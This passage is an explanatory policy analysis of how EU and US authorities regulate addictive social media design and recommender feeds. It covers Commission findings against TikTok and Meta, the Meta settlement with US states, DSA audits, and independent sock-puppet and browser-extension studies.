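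Even this simple rule leaves room for argument about how a company presents the choice. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling but switched them back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought summary proceedings against Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the choice last. Meta said it would appeal.

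### The duty to assess and reduce risks

None of these rules would have kept the 720 exercise and diet videos out of Ana's feed. The articles that might are much vaguer. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. It names four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including children's rights
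- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform finds, such as changing the design of an app or its recommender system.

An enforcer doesn't have to show that the feed made Ana ill, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. But someone must decide what a competent assessment would have foreseen, and the law gives little guidance. In the preprint *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues call the assessment of risks to fundamental rights "methodologically underspecified". They propose a decision tree that takes an assessor from one part of a platform to the people it affects, the rights at stake, and how severe, lasting and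 reversible the effects are. They developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, so it isn't an accepted standard.

In their method, an assessor asks how a particular part of the platform puts someone in a vulnerable position, rather than labelling fixed groups as vulnerable. This would suit Ana's case because, while she is recovering from an eating disorder, the video feed puts her in a vulnerable position and the job ads probably don't.

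### What the Commission has found so far

The European Commission, which enforces these duties for very large platforms, has applied them to addictive design and repetitive feeds in three sets of preliminary findings. The company can read the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok, the maximum would be about $11 billion if the fine is based on the turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

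The first set of preliminary findings, dated 6 February 2026, concerns four TikTok features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission argues that constant new videos put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. It says TikTok's assessment ignored warning signs such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night.

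The Commission also found TikTok's existing protections too weak. Users can easily dismiss its time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Tech Policy Press.

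At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. He also said that most of its 170 million EU users were children, which can't be right because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18.

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. It found that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how formats such as reels and stories could encourage excessive use. It also found that teenagers could easily dismiss the time management tools Meta switches on for them by default, and that these tools didn't meaningfully reduce use. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook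 in breach* (2026), the Commission asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Meta disagreed, according to a CNBC report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds* says the Commission's evidence in this case included a report by researchers at NYU Tandon and Northeastern University, who found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find.

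A risk report could use "two-hour time limit" to describe either a reminder that users can dismiss or a block that they can't lift, but the effects can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 teenagers would each spend four and a half hours a day on an app. If a reminder after two hours persuades 5% of them to stop, average daily use falls by seven and a half minutes. A block would cut it by two and a half hours.

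The findings of 6 November 2026 examine the algorithm in more detail. The Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. An official quoted by Mediafax said it was the first time the Commission had directly addressed recommender systems that rely on engagement. Another said the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

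TikTok already tries to vary its recommendations and has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found both ineffective. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* reports the Commission's explanation that the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to users' requests to see less of something. This fits the earlier audit, in which an unwanted topic returned once test accounts stopped pressing the button.

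The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

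The Commission had not issued a final decision in any of these three cases when it announced the November findings. By then, TikTok had faced five sets of accusations under the DSA without a fine. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* lists the others. One concerned researchers' access to data. Another concerned ad transparency and ended in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments. The third, from July 2026, concerned the protection of minors. The Commission wants TikTok to make videos from minors' public accounts visible by default only to people the minor has accepted, and to stop recommending those videos to other users.

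### Would the changes help Ana?

The invented scores below show what two of the Commission's suggestions might do. Ana has pressed "not interested" on a few diet videos but still tends to watch them to the end. The software chooses between another diet video and a football video by scoring each one. The score is 0.02 × the number of seconds she is predicted to watch, plus 1 × the chance of a like, minus 1 × the chance that she presses "not interested".

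| | Diet video | Football video |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viewing time | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Chance of a like | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 10% | 1% |
| Score now | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Score if "not interested" counts five times as much | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Score without viewing time | −0.06 | 0.05 |

Either change puts the football video first. But suppose Ana is in a worse phase of her illness, when she never presses the button on diet videos and likes more of them. With an 8% chance of a like and a 1% chance of "not interested", the diet video scores 0.47 under the current formula. It still beats the football video by 0.43 to 0.21 if the button counts five times as much, and by 0.07 to 0.05 if viewing time is left out. The changes help people who want to see less of a topic and say so, but some of the people most at risk may do neither.

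Dropping viewing time from ranking could also bring back misleading titles and thumbnails, which were one reason YouTube moved from clicks to watch time. The feed would depend more on clicks and likes, which creators also know how to attract.

A cap on repetition, such as at most 8 diet videos in 40, would address the harm more directly. TikTok would then have to classify sensitive topics reliably, and someone would have to choose the limit. The cap would apply to a keen amateur cook as well as to Ana, unless TikTok tried to infer which of them was ill.

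### What Meta agreed to in the United States

American states obtained more specific rules from Meta by suing it. They accused it of using addictive features to attract and keep young users, misrepresenting the risks, and breaking consumer protection and children's privacy laws. Meta denied the allegations. A federal judge approved a settlement on 26 August 2026, which ended the trial before its fifth day.

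The law firm Hunton summarises the consent decree, the court order that sets out the terms. Twenty-nine states take part. Florida didn't join and plans to go to trial. New Mexico had already separately won a $375 million jury verdict and a further $567 million award.

Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years under the settlement. The total could rise to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including that other social media companies accept comparable safety duties and payments. The settlement also includes about $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook data, and a $75 million fund for the states' costs.

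At $1.22 billion a year, the lower total is about 0.7% of Meta's revenue, if the internal projection mentioned earlier, which implies about $180 billion a year, is a fair guide. The changes to the apps could matter more. For the first five years, teenagers in the participating states get these defaults:

- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- at most two hours a day on Meta's social media platforms

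A parent must approve any relaxation of the time limits. Like counts on posts are hidden by default. Meta must tell parents how long their child spends on its platforms and whether the child repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Within a year, Meta must set up a system to assess whether users are under 13.

An enforcer can check most of these terms with a test account and a clock, without having to show that Meta's risk assessment was poor or that a reminder failed. An outside auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of the states, will evaluate how Meta carries out the terms and publish summaries of its reports. The states' role in choosing the auditor may make it more independent than Guidehouse, which Meta itself proposed.

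The defaults control when and how long teenagers use the apps, but do little about what the software recommends. If Ana were 15 and watched 40 half-minute videos a day, she would spend twenty minutes in the app and never reach the time limit, even if 24 of the videos were about exercise and diet. The decree lets teenagers choose a chronological feed of posts from people they are connected with, but this feed is not the default, and few TikTok users choose the similar option in Europe.

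Teenagers who reach Meta's limit can also open another company's app. That may be why part of the payment depends on what Meta's competitors accept. TikTok agreed in September 2026 to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

### Is a feed protected speech?

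Meta consented to its terms, but an American state that imposes similar ones by law should expect a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behavior.

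Ana's feed on X falls between the two. The sixty predictions about each post depend on her behaviour, but people at X choose the weights and write the visibility rules. The more a company's judgement shapes a feed, the stronger its claim to free speech. That claim is weaker for a feed that simply shows people whatever they will watch longest, which is the kind that worries the Commission most.

A California law prohibits platforms from giving minors "addictive" personalised feeds without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, sought to block the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (September 2025), a federal appeals court refused to block the feed rule as a whole, because whether a feed is expression depends on how each platform's algorithm works. Individual companies could still challenge the rule with evidence about their own algorithms.

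The court did block another part of the law, which required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. It considered this a content-based restriction that the state probably couldn't justify. Eleven months later, Meta accepted the same default in its settlement. States may thus be able to secure such defaults through settlements even when they can't require them by law, but only from companies that choose to settle. Hunton notes that the decree sets no precedent in states that didn't take part.

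### When a company drops the service

Companies can also avoid a rule by withdrawing the service it covers. An EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025 requires platforms to label political ads and disclose who paid for them. It allows these ads to be targeted with personal data only if people have given explicit consent for that purpose. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply, and Meta called the requirements "unworkable".

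Since then, no advertiser has been able to target voters with political ads through these companies' ad systems, which some supporters of the regulation may welcome. But small parties and charities have also lost a cheap way to reach people who don't follow them. Politicians can still post, but the feed algorithm determines how many people see those posts, and Twitter's holdout group showed that ranking can favour some parties. If a rule for ads leads campaigns to rely on the feed instead, the public may know less about why they see a political message.

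Companies are less likely to withdraw a service when a rule affects their main product. Google and Meta can do without political ads in the EU, but TikTok can hardly give up its feed in a market of 170 million users. But it can make a European version. Tama Leaver, an internet researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks differences in regulation will almost inevitably produce quite different versions of the same platforms.

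### Fixed rules or flexible duties?

The main argument for fixed rules is that breaches are easier and quicker to prove. The Commission opened its case on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 and needed almost 26 months to reach a preliminary view, after studying internal documents, reviewing research and interviewing experts. It could have checked in an afternoon whether autoplay was off by default. With a fixed rule, every company also knows in advance what it must do. The DSA's articles don't mention infinite scroll, and Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* treats "addictive design" as the Commission's own term. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises the question of whether the findings against Meta are lawful.

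Flexible duties also let companies make the first decisions about how they are supervised. A platform that doesn't look for compulsive use at night won't find it, and the regulator must then prove that it should have looked. Waldman's warning that risk assessments can become as mechanical as appeals also applies here.

Fixed rules fail when lawmakers target the wrong thing. The DSA's ban on sensitive data in ads and its required feed without profiling are fairly clear, but neither helps Ana much. If lawmakers prohibited infinite scroll, a company could comply by loading 500 videos at once. Only the open-ended duties let the Commission question how TikTok weighs viewing time, since nobody could have written a specific rule about that without knowing how the algorithm worked. If dropping viewing time made feeds worse, the Commission could revise its demand for one company more easily than the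 EU could amend a law.

A fixed rule therefore works best where the harm is well understood and the remedy is easy to state, as with notifications that wake a 13-year-old at 2 a.m. It is harder to say how much repetition is too much for an adult, so there the regulator would do better to require randomised tests, with the results broken down by age and by how much people use the app.

The Commission's guidelines on minors already combine the two approaches. Issued under Article 28's general duty to protect minors, they recommend that platforms turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default, keep notifications off during sleeping hours, and not expose minors to endless scrolling. The guidelines aren't binding in themselves, but a company that ignores them has to explain how else it keeps minors safe.

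National governments have little room to add design rules, because the DSA is meant to set the same rules throughout the EU. *Just One More Video…* explains that they may be able to set a minimum age for using social media, as long as they don't impose additional duties on the platforms. Khaleej Times reports that the EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and allow only limited, supervised access until 15. *Just One More Video…* warns that bans reduce the pressure on companies to improve their platforms for everyone, including the children who will join when they are old enough.

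The cases against TikTok could still produce fixed rules without a new law. If TikTok offered to limit how it uses viewing time and the Commission accepted, that commitment would become binding, as TikTok's promises on ad transparency did. But it would bind only TikTok, and the Commission would have to repeat the process for any other company.

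## How outsiders check: formal audits and independent tests

Audit firms and academic researchers regularly check platforms' systems from outside. Audit firms examine very large platforms every year under the DSA. They can question staff and read internal documents, but the platforms pay them. Researchers, whom the platforms don't pay, test the same platforms with simulated users or volunteers. They usually have to work out what the software does from the results alone.

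### An audit that the platform pays for

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with nearly all of the platform's DSA obligations, including those covering its complaint system, ads, risk assessment and the feed option that doesn't use profiling. The audit also checks whether the platform follows any voluntary codes it has signed.

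*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compares auditing a platform to auditing a bank. A bank's auditor doesn't examine every transaction, but checks the procedures the bank uses to spot suspicious ones. Similarly, a platform's auditor doesn't need to look at Ana's feed. But financial auditors have developed common standards over decades, while platforms still use different metrics and reporting formats, which makes them hard to compare.

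To keep auditors independent, the law bars conflicts of interest and limits how long they can work for the same platform. Auditors must also have technical expertise. The platform must give them access to its data and premises. It must also explain its algorithms and how they interact, according to Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software.

However, the platform has a large say in what counts as passing. The European Commission (2023) set detailed rules for these audits. According to the *Internet Regulation Updater* from Deloitte, itself a DSA auditor, the final version dropped any suggestion that auditors should replace management's criteria with their own. For example, if a platform decides that naming the ten most important signals is enough to explain its recommender system clearly, the auditor checks that it names ten signals. An auditor who thinks this benchmark is too easy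 can add a remark.

For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, or declines to reach one. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is usually negative if the platform failed even one obligation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in 2025, although only 6% of the conclusions on single obligations were negative. A platform with an independent 6% chance of failing each of 60 obligations would pass them all only 2.4% of the time (0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 0.024). The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms.

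### Different tests of the same rules

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers looked at how the auditors had tested a few rules on feeds and ads:

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
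|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed selects posts | Auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Auditors checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Auditors couldn't tell whether the options had worked throughout the period |
| No profiled ads for minors | Auditors said the sorting of minors and adults was reasonably accurate, but gave no figures | Auditors accepted the age that users had stated | Auditors gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so they left TikTok's age checks unexamined |
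| No ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data | Auditors checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories | Auditors noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Auditors checked that the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

"Reasonably accurate" is too vague to show how many users under 18 could still get profiled ads. On a platform with 10 million such users, 200,000 could still get them if the software recognised 98% of those users, and 2 million could if it recognised 80%.

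The law gives some basis for accepting a stated age, as the previous section explained, and Meta stopped showing any ads to users it identified as minors. But both Meta and its auditor treated teenagers as adults if they had lied about their age. The positive conclusion therefore means that Meta acted on the ages in its records, but minors may still have received profiled ads.

The checks on sensitive data cover only what advertisers can enter or upload, so they would not show whether the delivery model had learned to recognise people with diabetes from their behaviour, the harder problem described in the previous section.

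KPMG was the most open about what it couldn't verify. TikTok had changed its recommender systems during the year, and the auditors couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG's decision seems right, because an auditor without enough evidence shouldn't vouch for a system. But anyone comparing the conclusions would think TikTok's controls worked worse, even though the auditors may only have differed in how much evidence they required. Platforms that want to avoid negative conclusions also have a reason to prefer less demanding auditors.

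Even good access to a company's own explanations may not help much. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false.

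The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, so the missing accuracy figures may be in confidential annexes. They also develop the kind of behavioural test they recommend adding to the audits, which gives them an interest in the result. Still, they quote the auditors' own descriptions of their methods, and those methods differ so much that the conclusions aren't comparable.

### Did the audits improve?

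Audit results improved in the second round. In KPMG's comparison, the share of positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the rule, to zero.

These figures don't show how much the platforms improved, because KPMG's percentages leave out the obligations on which auditors declined to conclude. Suppose an auditor judges 100 obligations one year and finds 11 failures. If the auditor declines to judge five of those failures the next year, the failure rate falls from 11% to about 6% (6 ÷ 95), even though the platform hasn't changed. KPMG also audits TikTok, so it was partly assessing its own profession's work.

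Many platforms still gave little detail about how they weighted different signals. A platform could tell users that likes and replies affect the order of posts, then lower the weight on replies without changing that description. In Ana's feed, lowering that weight was enough to move the provocative post from first to last.

Some reports included a table of testing methods, while others didn't consistently specify how the auditors had tested each obligation. Encouragingly, no auditor relied solely on a company's internal controls when judging recommender systems. A control might be a rule that two managers must approve every ranking change. An auditor can check that both signed, but must also test the feed itself to know whether it works as described.

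Auditors were most useful where a duty leaves a clear record. They can draw a few hundred complaints at random, for example, and compare the dates on which users complained and received an answer. No such simple record shows whether Ana's 720 exercise and diet videos harmed her. In 2025, 43% of conclusions on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported were negative, up from 15% the year before. For the duty to tell users the outcome of a complaint, the figure rose from 15% to 24%. Explanations of why a platform had restricted a post improved, with negative conclusions falling from 26% to 5%.

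A more serious weakness in the 2026 round was that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). KPMG gave no assessment of TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein, including how Shein explained its recommender systems and let users change them.

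Comparing years also became harder because several companies changed how they scored risks. Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one document, which was 45% shorter. Some companies had not yet published their 2026 reports by 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir wrote. But the available reports suggest that audits were becoming more routine without becoming much better at testing algorithms.

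### Replacing a critical auditor

X's audits give the strongest reason to doubt auditors' independence. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI found X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, ads and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed its data-related risks separately but didn't produce the assessment.

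X leaves up some borderline posts but limits how many people see them. FTI also criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to consider how the policy could increase risk too, since posts that stay up can still do harm.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating, might reach a different view. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which together conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to reach a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice, and KPMG's comparison shows no negative conclusion for X on any individual obligation in 2025.

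X had reason to expect that BDO would give no opinion on the points where FTI had been most critical. That doesn't prove X changed auditors to get a milder report. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and some EU audit rules require them to do so periodically.

Auditors say they stay silent because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The possibility of unseen evidence is a good reason for caution, but not for saying nothing. FTI showed that an auditor can judge the evidence it has while an investigation continues. If auditors wait until every appeal is over, the systems that worry regulators most may go years without an independent opinion.

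Changing auditors doesn't always lead to a milder audit. The shopping site AliExpress also changed auditors after KPMG carried out its first audit. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which found that AliExpress hadn't shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. AliExpress had rated its own risk of fraud as "very low". FTI also rated Pornhub as failing to protect minors for the second year in a row.

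One solution would be for the Commission to choose the auditors. Very large platforms already pay it an annual supervisory fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and a similar fee could pay for audits. An auditor would then have less reason to please the platform, though it might have more reason to agree with the Commission. A compromise would be for both sides to choose the auditor together, as Meta and American states do under their settlement.

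### Six imitation users on TikTok

In an algorithmic audit, researchers feed a system controlled inputs and analyse what it returns. One common method uses sock-puppet accounts, test accounts that imitate users. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues used them to check whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising.

They worked in four steps:

1. They set up pairs of accounts, each with one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. The date of birth was TikTok's only clue to their age. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, appeared to be in Germany, and shared one interest: beauty, fitness or gaming.
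2. For one day, software searched for videos on each account's topic. It watched, liked and saved the relevant ones until it had watched 25 of them or considered 51 videos in all.
3. For ten days in December 2025, each account spent an hour a day on the For You feed, at the same time as its partner. An LLM read each video's title and description. If the video matched the account's interest, the software watched it to the end, liked it and saved it. Otherwise, it skipped the video at once.
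4. A second AI model looked at three frames from each video and decided whether it was a formal ad, a labelled commercial post, an unlabelled commercial post, or an ordinary video. It also identified the topic of each ad or commercial post.

Under the DSA, something counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, and nobody pays TikTok to spread the video, the video isn't an advertisement, so the ban on profiled ads for minors doesn't apply to it.

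The researchers measured profiling by comparing accounts of the same age:

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic shown to accounts with other interests

The 16-year-old interested in beauty saw 148 commercial posts, of which 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. The other two minors saw 89, of which 5 (5.6%) were about beauty. The profiling effect, which is the difference between the two percentages, was 86.3 percentage points.

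The accounts saw 7,095 videos in total, of which 1,346 were formal ads or commercial posts. Adding up the results by age gives the following picture:

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Videos seen | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal ads | 28 | 515 |
| Formal ads matching the account's interest | 4 (14%) | 109 (21%) |
| Labelled and unlabelled commercial posts | 237 | 566 |
| Commercial posts matching the account's interest | 217 (92%) | 450 (80%) |

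Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled ads for minors, but that minors still get highly personalised commercial posts. They have much more evidence for the second conclusion than for the first.

The minors saw only 28 formal ads. If TikTok had profiled them as much as the adults, about six of those ads would have matched their interests instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The 16-year-old interested in gaming got three gaming ads out of seven, which was statistically significant in the researchers' test, but that test is unreliable with so few ads. An exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives a probability of about 8% that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The study does show that TikTok rarely served these minors formal ads, which made up about 1% of the minors' videos and 11% of the adults'.

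For commercial posts, the profiling effect ranged from 84 to 93 points for minors and from 60 to 87 points for adults. The researchers point out that the effect for minors was five to eight times that of formal ads on adults, but it is fairer to compare commercial posts across the two age groups. TikTok personalised these posts for both groups, probably because it recommends them in the same way as ordinary videos. An account that likes only gaming videos will get more of them, including those in which someone is selling something.

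Researchers would have to compare commercial posts with other videos in the same feed to find out whether TikTok treats them differently. But the law has a gap either way. A company that can't use profiling to advertise to a 16-year-old can pay an influencer instead, and TikTok's recommender system may then show the influencer's post to the 16-year-olds the company wants to reach, without charge.

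The AI labels are less reliable than one might expect. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the AI on the type of video in 90.3% of cases, the other in 88.5%. But even if one in ten posts labelled commercial was really an ordinary video, that wouldn't explain the main result, a difference of 92% against 6%.

The small number of accounts is a bigger problem. The statistical test treats 237 commercial posts as independent, but they came from only three accounts, and early recommendations can influence everything an account sees later. The researchers excluded a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because both the AI and the human checkers had trouble classifying many of the videos. That pair's feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics. With 50 pairs, the researchers could have measured how much accounts with identical instructions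 differ.

### Changing real people's feeds

Test accounts can show what a platform recommends, but not how the recommendations affect people's opinions or feelings. To study those effects without the company's cooperation, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can read and alter a web page before the volunteer sees it.

The extension in the 2026 study of X from the first section only recorded people's feeds, so the study couldn't show how the feeds affected them. To measure those effects, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users. For instance, an extension on Ana's computer could detect the political provocation at the top of her feed and move it below the holiday photo and the news article, while another volunteer's extension would leave the order alone.

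*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An LLM identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. A browser extension made these posts less prominent for some participants and more prominent for others. The researchers then asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

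People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Each change moved the average rating by just over 2 points, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Someone who would have given the other party 20 points might give it 22 after seeing less of the material. The effect is small, but it came from changing how much people saw of one kind of post for only ten days.

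The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable effect on polarisation after three months. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who changed the visibility of one type of hostile post. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of these changes may offset each other. The platforms, years and participants also differed. It is quite possible that moving the most hostile posts affects how people feel about their opponents, even if removing ranking altogether has little effect.

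This method's great advantage is that X didn't have to approve the experiment or supply the data. But a browser extension only changes the website, and many people mainly use the phone app. Like the 2020 experiments, such a test also doesn't measure how people would change what they post if the company altered the ranking for everyone.

### What each method can prove

The methods fail in different ways, so a platform can object to any one of them:

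| Method | What it can establish | What the platform can object |
|---|---|---|
| Formal audit | Whether the company has the required procedures and follows them | Little, since it chose the auditor and often the benchmark |
| Paired test ads | Whether two ads reach different groups under the same conditions | The ads differed in some way that the researchers overlooked |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Whether the system responds differently to an age, interest or action | No real person behaves like this |
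| Browser extension that records feeds | What a group of real users saw | The volunteers aren't typical |
| Browser extension that changes feeds | Whether the change affected those users | The volunteers aren't typical, and the effect may fade |

The objection that test accounts behave unrealistically is strong when researchers want to estimate how much of a certain kind of content real teenagers see. The TikTok accounts liked every relevant video and immediately skipped all others, so their feeds were probably more one-sided than those of most 16-year-olds. The objection is weaker when researchers are testing whether a protection works. If a platform says it never shows profiled ads to minors, a few well-documented cases are enough to disprove the claim, even if the test accounts behaved oddly.

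Volunteers' behaviour is real, but people who let researchers read their feeds may be more interested in politics or less worried about privacy than others. Assigning volunteers to groups at random makes the comparison between groups fair, but they may still differ from other people who use X.

All of these results also become outdated. TikTok's feature explaining its recommendations disappeared while Solarova and colleagues were writing about it. X says it changed the weight on replies in July 2026, so any study of its feed from before then describes a formula that X no longer uses. Researchers have also struggled to reproduce older audits of TikTok, as an earlier section explained. The remedy is to run the same test every month and treat the results as a series. This takes more work than a single study, because someone has to get the test accounts working again each time the platform changes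 its interface or blocks them.

Such repeated tests also need a sound way to draw conclusions. *Beyond the Checkbox* suggests concluding that a platform profiles minors if minors don't get significantly fewer personalised ads than adults. Under that rule, researchers who collected less data would accuse platforms more often, because small samples rarely show statistically significant differences. The later TikTok study used a better comparison, between minors with different interests.

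Solarova and colleagues want the yearly audits to include tests like theirs. An auditor with access to TikTok's records could examine a random sample of 100,000 ads shown to users who gave their age as under 18, instead of 28 formal ads, and check whether teenagers who watch gaming videos get more gaming ads than other teenagers. This would settle the question that the six accounts left open, except for teenagers who lied about their age.

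### Asking the platform for data

Researchers can also get data from very large platforms in two ways under Article 40 of the DSA. Eligible researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, can access data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and share counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also request non-public data after a national regulator has vetted them and their project. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess the measures against them.

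Researchers could use internal data to answer questions that they can't answer with any outside test. For example, they could find out what share of TikTok's users aged 13 to 17 saw more than 500 videos about diet and exercise in a month, and how many of those users had pressed "not interested". The results would cover everyone with a stated age in that range, rather than three test accounts or a few hundred volunteers. The researchers would still depend on the company to extract the data correctly, as Guidehouse did when it checked Meta's housing ads.

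So far, even public data has been hard to get. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures at Meta and TikTok often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. This affected research on whether minors see illegal or harmful content, the Commission found. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations* reports that it had by then issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to four platforms.

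The auditors reached different results from the Commission. KPMG's comparison shows that no auditor gave a negative conclusion on Article 40 in 2025, though KPMG notes that they did limited testing and that investigations were under way. The Commission's findings were preliminary, so the auditors may still be right about some platforms. But the audit reports alone gave little sign that researchers were having such trouble.

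X is the first platform to have paid a price for this, at least on paper. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaching transparency duties, two years after opening its investigation. One part of the case concerned the blue checkmark that X sells to users. The other two concerned outsiders' ability to examine the platform:

- **Researcher access.** The Commission found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with software that copies posts from web pages, and that its procedure for granting access put unnecessary obstacles in their way.
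- **The ad archive.** Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the ads they show. X's archive lacked essential information, such as what an ad was about and who had paid for it, and X made the archive slow and difficult to use.

Price is another obstacle. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, citing the Oxford Internet Institute and Sky, reports that X charges up to $5,000 a month for academic access to its data interface. At that rate, access alone could cost a two-year project $120,000.

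The fine didn't cover X's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, an area where FTI had strongly criticized the company. The Commission was still investigating X's compliance with that duty when it announced the fine.

European courts have so far refused to let companies postpone publishing their ad archives while they challenge the DSA. One court temporarily excused Amazon from publishing information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling. Peers reports that courts also rejected similar requests from pornography sites.

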